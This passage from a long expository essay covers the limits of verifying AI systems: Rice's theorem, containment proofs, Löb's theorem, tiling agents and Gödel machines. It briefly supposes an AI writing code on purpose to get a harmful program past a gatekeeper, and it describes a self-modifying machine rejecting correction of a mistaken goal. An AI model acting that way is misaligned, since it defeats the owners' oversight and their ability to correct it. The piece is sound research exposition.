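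The same argument shows that checking a program can be impractical even though real computers are finite. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ different states. If it hasn't opened the safe after that many steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever, so a gatekeeper can in principle determine whether it ever will. But for some programs of this size, any gatekeeper that is always right needs a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ. For 300 bits, enough to store about 37 characters of text, 2ᵐ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

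### How often random programs are hard

These proofs rely on specially designed programs. To see how often hard-to-test programs arise by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe, and most of those opened the safe within a few steps. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 per cent, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. A 128-step test missed none at any length. He concludes that the obstruction comes from adversarially designed programs, not typical ones.

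For the secrecy rule, longer tests stopped missing leaks but still raised false alarms on up to 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs. In the longest tests, every false alarm came from a program that publishes the same endless sequence at different speeds for the two memos, so one report is longer than the other whenever the test stops.

These error rates exclude programs whose behaviour none of his methods could determine, and a program that opens the safe very late could easily be among them. AI systems also don't write instructions at random. Still, the result fits ordinary experience, since programmers rarely write code that accidentally depends on an unsolved problem for its safety. An AI trying to get a harmful program past a gatekeeper might write such code on purpose. The gatekeeper can refuse any program it cannot confirm is safe, as long as the owner accepts that it will refuse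 some safe programs too.

### Old theorems in new papers

Pérez-Acle says that he builds on classical results. His theorem about certificates adapts the Rice–Shapiro theorem, an extension of Rice's theorem, and his theorem about time limits adapts a standard result about computing time. His construction for the safe follows Alfonseca and colleagues, whose *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) received a lot of press attention after a journal published it in 2021. They describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms humans. It follows that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will harm humans. Their program runs the computation directly instead of simulating it, so their proof must also assume that the computation itself is harmless.

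This part of their paper is a case of Rice's theorem. They go further and claim that nobody can contain a superintelligent machine, because it could run any program and containing it would require predicting whether that program will do harm. But containment doesn't always require prediction. If a program can spend money only through the purchasing agent's payment code, that code keeps its spending under 100 pounds without predicting what the program will do. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

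Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims more broadly, in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, that no verifier for a general AI can be sound, complete and fast all at once. He defines a general AI as one that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction. For unlimited inputs, he relies on Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. By Gödel's theorem, if a program can list the axioms of a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic, the system can neither prove nor refute some statements.

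For finite machines, Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the sentences of first-order logic, a standard formal language, that are true in every finite structure. The proof describes a program's run as a grid of times and memory cells, and a finite grid fits the description if and only if the program stops. Gumbau Mezquita treats the finite structures as possible hardware configurations and concludes that no algorithm can certify that a safety property holds across all of them.

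This conclusion is too strong if the owner has a particular property in mind. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that handles every sentence, but a single sentence may have a proof that covers all finite structures. Similarly, the proof of the 100-pound limit uses induction to cover purchase sequences of every finite length.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, also argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast, but is more careful about current systems. Rice's theorem applies to systems that can carry out any computation, and Agarwal notes that deployed language models strictly speaking can't, because their context windows are fixed and their numerical precision is finite. For these models, Agarwal relies on earlier proofs that checking finite networks is NP-hard, so no method is fast in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

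Agarwal's second argument is that a fast verifier may not get enough evidence to tell an aligned system from a misaligned one, because the two may agree on every input it can test in the time available, like the two agents on the lava bridge. In the paper's example, a system takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a fixed parameter θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same outputs at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, so tests at those points can't distinguish them.

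The argument is valid for testing but not for proof, because a verifier that can read the system's code can look up θ. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, yet the proof assumes that the verifier learns about it only by trying inputs. The paper's own experiment doesn't fit that assumption, because it uses a method that calculates bounds on a network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. The method certified a small trained network on 49 per cent of the region of interest, which contains infinitely many inputs, but was inconclusive for the region as a whole. Agarwal takes the inconclusive result as the predicted loss of completeness. However, the network was only 95 per cent accurate on a grid of test points, so it may actually break the rule somewhere.

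The papers also differ in what a verifier is required to do. Alfonseca and colleagues require a correct answer for every program, however long it takes. Pérez-Acle allows his gatekeeper to wait forever on programs that it shouldn't approve, and shows that even this weaker requirement is impossible to meet. Agarwal and Gumbau Mezquita also require speed, which lets them draw a conclusion about a single finite system, but only that verifying it may take too long. Even that conclusion depends on unproved assumptions about computing time.

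### One program at a time

Rice's theorem implies that every verifier fails on some program, but not that every verifier fails on the same program. For any single safe program, an algorithm that always prints "safe" gives the right answer. That algorithm provides no evidence of safety, but it shows that only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable. Whether a particular AI system will ever break a rule is a single question, and its answer may be provable.

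The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge objected to Alfonseca and colleagues' argument in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which is entirely predictable. Engineers study particular programs and can write them in ways that make verification easier. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports a proof of that hypothesis too, which had been open since 1859.

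CSER answers the claim that a superintelligent machine might run any program by arguing that its designers could build it not to. This is harder now that language models write and run code as part of their work, the situation Pérez-Acle studies. An owner can still restrict the language the model writes in, or require a proof with every program. CSER also concedes that a program can be predictable in principle but too complex to predict in practice.

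A particular program can lack a proof in a weaker sense, relative to a given formal system of axioms and rules. Suppose everything the system proves about programs is true. If every safe program had a proof of safety in the system, a gatekeeper could confirm all the safe programs by going through every possible proof in turn. Pérez-Acle's first theorem rules that out, so some safe programs have no proof in the system. One example is the program that searches for its own certificate, if the certificates are proofs in the system. A stronger system may prove these programs safe, but it will leave others unproved. This gives no reason to expect that an ordinary purchasing agent lacks a proof.

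### Systems built to stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and propose a way around it. Developers would build systems only from a finite set of components and operations that they have proved to have the right property, instead of testing arbitrary systems. They would also make sure that the system always halts.

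An earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains why the question becomes decidable if the system always halts and its input has a fixed length of L bits. It assumes a *judge*, a program that takes an input and an output and determines whether the output is acceptable. A verifier can then run the system on all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output with the judge. This is impractical even for short inputs. A message of 125 characters takes about 1,000 bits, which allows roughly 10³⁰¹ different inputs.

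Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to run the judge while the system is in use. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system instead sends a default output that the judge accepts. Every output the system sends then passes, whatever the model inside does, much as the payment code enforces its limit on any agent. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say defining the judge is the main difficulty.

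A language model can produce each answer in a limited number of steps, but an agent runs the model in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that this makes alignment decidable but does not make the agent aligned. Agents also create a problem for a judge that checks one output at a time, because it can miss the outputs' combined effect. It could approve ten separate payments of 20 pounds even though the total limit is 100 pounds. The payment code avoids this by keeping a running total.

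Building from verified parts also works better for halting than for alignment. If two layers of a neural network always finish, then a network that runs them one after the other always finishes too. Melo and colleagues offer no comparable parts for building a system that does what its owner wants. Parts that each follow a rule on their own can break it when combined, as two copies of the payment code can when they run at the same time.

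Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to machines that halt doesn't remove the difficulty. He grants that an algorithm can check any one finite system, though it may take far too long. But he argues that a general AI needs a guarantee covering whatever finite system it turns itself into next, and that Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules this out. Melo and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a decidable question may take too long to answer in practice. The rest of his objection applies to an AI that can rewrite itself without restriction, whereas they propose to fix the parts and the ways of combining them. If every permitted combination preserved the property, one proof by induction would cover the infinitely many systems that could be built from those parts, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem wouldn't rule it out. The more serious problem is that nobody has such a set of parts for a capable AI system.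 The judge and the counter are both wrapped around an ordinary language model, and neither reveals anything about what the model itself is trying to do.

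## Can an AI system prove that its own reasoning can be trusted?

An AI system can prove that a particular action is safe or that its own code follows a given rule. But if its reasoning is consistent, it can't use that reasoning to prove that everything it proves is true. This matters when an agent has to decide whether to hand its work to a copy of itself, because it may not know in advance what the copy will do. Kurt Gödel published the basic limit in 1931, and Martin Löb extended it in 1955. This limit applies to a single system reasoning about itself, whereas Rice's theorem is about tests that must work on every program.

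### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose an agent reasons in a formal theory T, a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the natural numbers. Mathematicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so T can express statements about what a program does and even about what T proves. Three pieces of notation help:

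- T ⊢ P means that T proves the statement P.
- □P is a statement in T's own language, meaning "T proves P".
- Safe(a) means that action a is safe, in whatever exact sense the principal has specified.

The agent takes an action a only if it has found a proof of Safe(a) in T. An owner who believes that everything T proves is true can therefore conclude that every action the agent takes is safe.

Now suppose the agent buys office supplies and has to shut down overnight. It can leave the work to an exact copy that follows the same rule, but first it has to prove that doing so is safe. It can read the copy's code, so it can prove, for any purchase b, that the copy makes the purchase only if □Safe(b). To conclude that the purchase will be safe, it also needs

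> □Safe(b) → Safe(b).

This is a *trust principle*: if T proves that an act is safe, then the act is safe. The agent needs this principle for every purchase the copy might make, and also to rely on proofs that the agent itself will find tomorrow.

The owner just used this principle, and it looks harmless. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013), an interview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein, a mathematician, points out that the designers must trust proofs in T, or they would have given the agent a different theory. It seems natural that the agent should be able to trust those proofs too.

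### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A contradiction would let it prove anything, so T is consistent exactly when it doesn't prove a plainly false statement such as 0 = 1. Logicians write ⊥ for such a statement, and T can express its own consistency as ¬□⊥, "T does not prove ⊥".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory that contains a certain amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

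> If T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□⊥.

Since ⊥ is false, "not □⊥" is equivalent to "□⊥ implies ⊥". A proof of consistency would therefore be a proof of the trust principle for the single statement 0 = 1. Löb's theorem covers every other statement as well:

> If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T can prove P itself. The converse also holds, because a theory that proves P also proves every statement of the form "if Q, then P". The agent can therefore prove the trust principle for exactly those purchases it could prove safe directly, where it doesn't need the principle.

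Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had constructed a sentence equivalent to "T does not prove this sentence", which is true but unprovable if T is consistent. Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to "T proves H". H is true if T proves it and false otherwise, and it is not obvious which. Since H and □H are equivalent in T, T proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem T proves H.

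### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof relies on three facts about □:

1. If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. A proof is a finite object, and T can verify each of its steps.
2. T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B.
3. T ⊢ □A → □□A. The reasoning behind the first fact is simple enough for T to carry out.

It also needs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences, now known as the diagonal lemma, provides one for any P. L refers to itself through its code number, so it doesn't have to contain a copy of itself.

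Assume that T ⊢ □P → P. Then T proves each of these lines:

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → P) | L is equivalent to □L → P |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → P)) | Fact 1 and line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → P) | Fact 2 and line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □P) | Fact 2 and line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Fact 3 |
| 6 | □L → □P | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | The assumption |
| 8 | □L → P | Lines 6 and 7 |
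| 9 | L | L is equivalent to line 8 |
| 10 | □L | Fact 1 and line 9 |
| 11 | P | Lines 8 and 10 |

T proves the first six lines for any P, even 0 = 1. They establish only that a proof of L would lead to a proof of P. Line 7 uses the trust principle to go from "T proves P" to P. This makes L provable, which gives the □L that line 8 requires.

### Why the agent would approve everything

Suppose an agent is allowed to take any act that its formal system, T, proves safe. If T proved the trust principle for every act (that if T proves the act safe, then it is safe), then by Löb's theorem T would prove every act safe. The agent could find a proof that emptying the owner's bank account is safe, and its rule would allow it to go ahead.

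T would also be inconsistent. Suppose "safe" means that total spending stays within 100 pounds, and the agent considers a first purchase of 500 pounds. Safe(b) is then the statement 500 ≤ 100. T would prove this statement by Löb's theorem and its negation by ordinary arithmetic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the *Löbian obstacle* in their paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The abstract in MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) defines "tiling" agents as agents that approve building very similar agents, which then do the same, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward way to formalise such an agent runs into Löb's theorem.

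Adding the trust principle to T as an axiom doesn't solve the problem. It creates a stronger theory, T⁺, which proves that T's theorems are true and is consistent if they are. An agent that reasons in T⁺ can therefore approve a copy that reasons in T, but it can't approve an exact copy of itself, because that copy would also reason in T⁺. Each generation would have to use a weaker theory than the last, and researchers have looked for ways to avoid this decline.

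### Three things that "proving itself safe" can mean

An AI can still prove that a particular act is safe. If the agent has spent 60 pounds and wants to buy paper for 30, T proves that 60 + 30 ≤ 100. The agent can use this proof without first proving that T is reliable in general, just as a mathematician can.

An AI can also prove that its own code implements a given rule. An agent with access to its source code could prove that the program never makes a purchase unless its proof checker has accepted a proof that the purchase is safe. This is ordinary program verification, like the seL4 team's work on their kernel, and it makes no difference that the program and the prover are the same system. Similarly, a theorem about one of the verified proof checkers that Breitner describes can establish that the checker accepts only proofs that follow the rules of its logic, but not that those rules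 never lead to a false conclusion.

A consistent T can't prove that everything it proves is true. T can't even express this claim as one sentence, because Alfred Tarski proved that a theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own language. Logicians instead write an infinite list of statements, □P → P (if T proves P, then P) for each sentence P. By Löb's theorem, T proves only the statements in this list for which it also proves P.

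The difference between these claims can decide how a designer should build the copy. Consider two ways of enforcing the 100-pound limit:

- One copy adds the price to the total so far and pays if the result is at most 100.
- The other searches for a proof in T that the new total is at most 100, and pays if it finds one.

If T is consistent, neither copy will ever overspend. The agent can prove this for the copy that does the addition, using the same induction as for the original payment code, but not for the copy that searches for proofs. To show that this second copy will never make a first purchase of 500 pounds, the agent would have to show that T never proves 500 ≤ 100, which amounts to proving that T is consistent.

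A designer can therefore avoid the Löbian obstacle wherever a program can check safety directly, as with spending limits and lists of approved accounts. The obstacle comes back when an act is safe only if a condition holds in infinitely many future cases. For example, the agent might sign a contract that should never cost the owner more than 100 pounds, whatever orders the supplier sends. No program can try every sequence of orders, so the copy has to rely on a proof.

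### What a self-certificate is worth

An owner might want the AI to prove that its own reasoning is consistent. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* introduces Gödel's second theorem as the result that no sufficiently strong theory can prove its own consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the condition that the theory is consistent. This condition is needed because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

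If a theory contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorem to apply, it can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. The logician Dan Willard has constructed consistent theories that do prove their own consistency, but they are too weak to prove that every two numbers have a product. Even in these theories, the proof is poor evidence of consistency, because an inconsistent theory would also prove itself consistent.

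An owner shouldn't count the lack of such a proof against an AI system, because every consistent theory with enough arithmetic lacks one.

A consistency proof in a different theory is more informative. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent. Someone who doubts Lean's logic can now examine those axioms instead, which mathematicians have studied for decades, but the axioms then become part of the trusted base.

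Even a convincing proof that T is consistent would not fully justify the trust principle, though it would justify trusting T's proofs of prohibitions. If a consistent T proves that a program never opens a safe, then the program never does. If the program did open the safe, the steps of its run up to that point would give a proof in T that it does, and T would be inconsistent.

Promises to do something are different, because a consistent theory can prove false ones. Take a program that goes through all the proofs in T and answers a customer only when it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the customer waits forever. But T can't prove this, because that would prove its own consistency, so adding the axiom "the program eventually answers the customer" to T creates no contradiction. An agent reasoning in the new theory could then promise the customer an answer that never comes.

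### Whether practical systems need this kind of trust

Many people doubt that the Löbian obstacle matters for real AI. An agent could analyse its particular successor, as engineers do with other programs, without relying on a general principle that T can be trusted. For example, if the copy can only buy paper, pens or envelopes tonight, the agent can prove now that each purchase is safe.

This works only if the agent can foresee the options. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that it can't when its successor is more intelligent. If an agent could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. The paper contrasts checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, which current verification methods could do, with checking an artificial general that has to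 run a whole war. The agent would have to reason abstractly, along the lines of "my successor reasons as I do, and my reasoning is sound, so its reasoning is sound", but Löb's theorem blocks this argument.

Soares and Fallenstein call such reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict the behaviour of machines smarter than they are. *Vingean reflection*, an article on LessWrong, gives the everyday example of a chess player who decides to think for another minute. The player can't predict what those thoughts will be, but expects them to be aimed at winning. The problem can also arise when a successor is no smarter than its predecessor. The overnight copy of the purchasing agent, for example, may receive offers that nobody has written yet.

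The reply shows that an agent needs some way to trust a successor without foreseeing its acts, but not that the agent needs to trust everything T proves. The agent can prove that the copy that checks its spending by addition will stay within the limit, whatever offers the copy receives. How much the obstacle matters therefore depends on how much of safety a designer can reduce to direct checks. That could be most of it for an agent with a few firm prohibitions, but it is probably very little for one that is supposed to pursue its owner's goals in unfamiliar situations.

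Another objection is that practical AI systems don't decide what to do by searching for proofs. People don't either, and they predict their own behaviour reasonably well. In the MIRI interview, Fallenstein agrees that a realistic AI would have to reason with probabilities, and calls the proof-searching agent a toy model. She gives two reasons for studying it anyway. One is that arguments like Löb's also apply to simple forms of probabilistic reasoning, so the problem may remain when the agent is uncertain. The other is that an AI that rewrites itself many times must keep the risk of error at each step tiny. If it makes a billion rewrites and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, about a thousand will. For a 99 per cent chance of avoiding any such error, the risk per rewrite has to be around one in 100 billion.

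Her interviewer quotes the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who would start from statistics instead of logic. Steinhardt suggests using *martingales*, a kind of random process, to bound the chance of failure over a very long period even if every step involves some randomness. Fallenstein accepts that this allows slightly larger risks at some steps, but she argues that most steps would still need extreme confidence. She says experiments can't provide that confidence because nobody can simulate how today's rewrite will turn out once the system has become far more capable, and she concludes that formal proof is the only known way to get it.

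That conclusion assumes that the system changes itself an enormous number of times with nobody checking the changes. If people approve each new version and can still correct a bad one, a higher error rate at each step may be tolerable. A proof also can't bring the total risk down to one in 100 billion if the specification has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, although this is a single risk that doesn't have to grow with every rewrite. Yudkowsky (2013) makes a version of this point in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, writing that if the axioms are true, a chain of proofs has no significant extra chance of failing at each step.

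Yudkowsky describes the paper's agents as very far from a realistic AI. He compares them to a machine that plays perfect chess with unlimited computing power. Nobody could build one, but he argues that someone who can't describe it doesn't understand the game well enough to write a practical chess program. One reader of his post replied that there are so many possible AI designs that work on any one of them is unlikely to be relevant. The systems that companies have built since then give some support to that view. They are trained neural networks, and their developers approve new versions mainly on the basis of tests, without proof that they will be safe, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this.

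The agent can prove in T that if everything T proves about safety is true, then the copy's purchases will be safe. It can't act on this proof, because its rule requires one without the "if". But a developer who wants a proof and already believes T's axioms can accept the condition and switch on the copy. The copy can produce the same conditional proof for its own replacement, but somebody outside the system has to accept the condition again each time.

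## Can an AI system change itself and prove that its goals will survive?

In principle, an AI system can reject every change to its own code that it can't prove to be an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, designed such a system on paper in 2003. Getting a long line of successors to do the same is harder, because by Löb's theorem a consistent theory can't prove that its own proofs are trustworthy. Researchers have found several ways around this problem, but each has a drawback. These methods also preserve whatever goals the designer wrote down, which may not be the goals the owner intended.

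### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts that run side by side. A problem solver deals with the outside world, while a proof searcher looks for useful changes to the program. The searcher reasons from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, the environment and the utility function u. Usually u is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

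The searcher generates pieces of code that could rewrite any part of the machine, including the searcher itself. The machine runs such a piece of code only after proving that

> u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching).

The machine doesn't have to calculate how much reward it would earn with or without a change, only show which amount is larger. For example, if a new price-comparison routine gives the same answers as the old one in half the time, the machine may be able to prove that installing it is worthwhile.

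Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that whenever the machine rewrites itself, doing so has higher utility than waiting for any alternative the searcher would find later. This is because the machine compares rewriting now with continuing to search, which includes every later rewrite. If waiting for a better one were worthwhile, rewriting now would not have the higher utility. The machine therefore never makes a small improvement that would prevent a larger one.

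The theorem assumes that a formula can express the utility function and that the axioms are consistent. The axioms must also be true for the rewrite to be an improvement, since a consistent description of the wrong processor can lead to a valid proof that a harmful rewrite is useful. The axioms about the environment are the hardest to get right. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that they rest on arbitrary assumptions about probabilities, which makes proofs about the environment no more reliable than statistical estimates. This is a fair criticism of a proof that a new sales strategy will pay off, but not of a proof that two routines always give the same answers.

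The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve. The machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove, and Schmidhuber notes that for some environments and utility functions it can't prove any. Löb's theorem makes this a problem in quite ordinary cases, such as doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove the value of this change, but finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine's only information about them is that the searcher will have proved them good. To conclude that they are good, it needs the trust principle, which Löb's theorem rules out.

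### Whose goals survive

A Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. This rule protects the original goal even if that goal is mistaken. Suppose an owner wants useful office supplies but writes a utility function that counts parcels delivered. The machine learns to split each order into as many parcels as possible. Changing the function to count useful items would solve the problem, but the machine would reject the change because it would lead to fewer parcels.

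Schmidhuber gives a more extreme case. If the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible, it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, because doing so is an improvement by its own utility function.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes the alignment problem, where a human tries to build an AI that will help with the human's goals, from the tiling problem, where an agent tries to make sure that its future versions will help with its own goals. Solving the tiling problem first could make a mistake in the agent's goals permanent.

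### A ladder of theories

The simplest repair of the Löbian obstacle repeats the step from T to the stronger theory T⁺, which trusts T's proofs. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. T₁ adds the trust principle for T₀'s proofs, and T₂ adds it for T₁'s. Three generations of agents that act only on proofs then go as follows:

1. Agent A reasons in T₂ and considers switching on agent B, which reasons in T₁. A can read B's code and prove that B acts only on proofs in T₁. T₂ trusts those proofs, so A can prove that whatever B does will be safe.
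2. B approves agent C, which reasons in T₀, by the same argument.
3. C can still buy paper when T₀ proves the purchase safe. It can't approve an exact copy of itself, because T₀ doesn't trust T₀.

The owner has to believe only T₂, and A and B both have proofs that their successors are safe. But later agents can prove less, and the sequence of agents ends after a number of generations fixed at the start.

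Mathematicians can use infinite ordinals to extend the ladder beyond all the finite levels, which would let the first agent choose any number of generations. But the line of agents would still end, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

### Trust without end

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who named the Löbian obstacle, also looked for an endless sequence of agents. Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions from their paper in which every agent can prove that activating the next one is justified, and no agent's theory falls below a chosen strength.

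One construction uses an infinite sequence of theories W₀, W₁, W₂, .... Each Wₙ contains Peano arithmetic and assumes that whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true, provided that n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. An agent that uses Wₙ can check this condition by calculation. If set theory is consistent, the check always succeeds, so each agent can trust the next for ever.

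The theories are then consistent too, but each has the strange flaw of proving that set theory contains a contradiction. Their proofs that something will never happen are still reliable, but their proofs that something will happen may have false conclusions.

### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky described in 2013 how an agent's trust in its later copies can go wrong. Suppose an agent must eventually renew its owner's insurance, with no deadline, and a new copy takes over each day. A copy may leave the job undone only if it can prove that a later copy will do it.

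Today's copy can reason that tomorrow's copy will either renew the insurance or leave it for later. If tomorrow's copy leaves it, that copy will have proved that a later one will renew it, and today's copy trusts such proofs. Today's copy concludes that someone will renew the insurance either way, so it leaves it for later. Every later copy reasons the same way, and nobody ever renews the insurance.

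Agents that reason in W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on have exactly the trust that this argument requires. Each would put the job off, with a valid proof that a later copy will do it, and no copy ever would. A deadline would prevent this, because if the owner needs the insurance by Friday, Friday's copy can't leave the job to a later one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction, *parametric polymorphism*, builds an unspecified deadline into the theory. The symbol κ stands for a natural number, but the theory doesn't say which. For every statement φ about κ, the theory T(κ) has the axiom

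> If κ > 0 and T(κ) proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that trusts a proof must therefore replace κ with κ − 1 in the conclusion, but every agent can use the same theory. Suppose an agent has to prove that its spending will stay within the limit for κ days. It checks today's purchases itself. Tomorrow's copy will act only if it has proved that the limit will hold for κ days from tomorrow, and the axiom lets today's agent conclude that it will hold for κ − 1 of them. Together with today, that makes κ days. Tomorrow's copy can use the same argument about its own successor, and so can every later copy.

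People can confirm from outside the theory that it is safe to use. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so everything T(κ) proves is true for κ = 0. That makes the axioms true for κ = 1, so everything T(κ) proves is also true for κ = 1, and the same argument continues for every number.

This works well for prohibitions, because a limit that holds for κ days, whatever the value of κ, holds forever. It is less useful for tasks. "Someone renews the insurance within κ days" has to be true even if κ is 0, so the agent can prove it only by renewing the insurance today. This stops the agent from procrastinating, but also from waiting a week for a better price.

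### A rule that every successor must carry

A designer can also require every version to contain the same safety component, such as the purchasing agent's payment code, and to refuse any successor that lacks it. An agent can check this by comparing text, without having to prove that its successor reasons well. By induction, every version has the payment code. If that code is the only way to spend money, no version exceeds the spending limit, however much the rest of the system changes. Weaver similarly suggests restricting which parts of its source code a machine may rewrite.

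The fixed component could also be a proof checker for a theory T, which would allow a wider range of actions. No version can prove that T is trustworthy, but none needs to, because the owner accepts T once at the start. However, no version can correct a mistake in the rule or move to a better theory. A commenter on Demski's *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, would accept a similar restriction and prefers research on systems with a fixed top level, as long as the AI beneath it can become very powerful.

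A rule for accepting successors is easy to get wrong. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* illustrates this with a toy program X that can be asked whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program Y as its successor. X wins if it answers yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on.

If program X accepts only exact copies of itself, it wins, but it rejects harmless edits. If X accepts a program Y only when Peano arithmetic proves that Y wins, X can't accept itself. X could instead accept Y whenever Peano arithmetic proves the statement S, "if X wins, then Y wins". X would then accept itself, but it would also accept every other program, including those that lose. If S is provable, X accepts Y, and by definition a winning program accepts only programs that win, so S is true. Peano arithmetic can prove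 this implication from "S is provable" to S. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S itself, so X accepts Y.

In the post's solution, X accepts Y if arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer generations than X. X itself passes this test. X accepts chocolate, so it can't lose in the first generation, and neither can any successor it accepts. X therefore can't lose in two generations, so its successors can't either, and so on. The argument assumes that what arithmetic proves is true, but only the person judging X needs that assumption.

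### Trust by degrees

Löb's theorem is about proof, and agents that reason with probabilities can avoid it. The theorem's proof relies on the rule that a proof of A and a proof of "if A, then B" together give a proof of B. But an agent that is 90 per cent confident of each premise may be only 80 per cent confident of B. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

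An agent that knows its own probabilities exactly still faces a contradiction when it considers the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent gives it a probability below one half, it knows the sentence is true and should be certain of it. If the agent gives it a higher probability or exactly one half, it knows the sentence is false and should give it a probability of zero. The agent can avoid the contradiction by being slightly uncertain about its own probabilities.

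Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, works in this way. A logical inductor gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, as in a betting market, and revises the prices as it learns which statements have proofs. It sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the inductor consistently misjudged its own future prices, a trader could profit from the mistake. It therefore learns to trust its future self, roughly in the sense that

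> E_today[X | the later estimate of X is at least p] is at least p.

If the purchasing agent reasons like this and imagines that tomorrow's copy is 99 per cent sure a purchase is safe, today's agent is also about 99 per cent sure, even if it can't tell which purchase the copy will consider. It can trust the copy in this way without moving to a weaker theory.

A logical inductor's guarantee holds only in the long run, and nobody can say when its estimates will become good enough. It learns from its losses, but one early mistake could still empty the owner's account. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

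*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes changing the logic instead, using systems of knowledge and belief in which Löb's argument fails. Any such system must give up an ingredient of Löb's proof, such as the rule for combining two proofs or the construction of self-referential sentences.

### Agents with no wish to change

Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would want to change itself. They say a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties isn't motivated to change them.

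Many agents would have a reason to rewrite themselves. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for 10 dollars. On tails, it pays the agent 100 dollars, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = 45 dollars. But after heads, paying only loses the agent money, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, it would therefore want to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything, so it pays without needing a rewrite.

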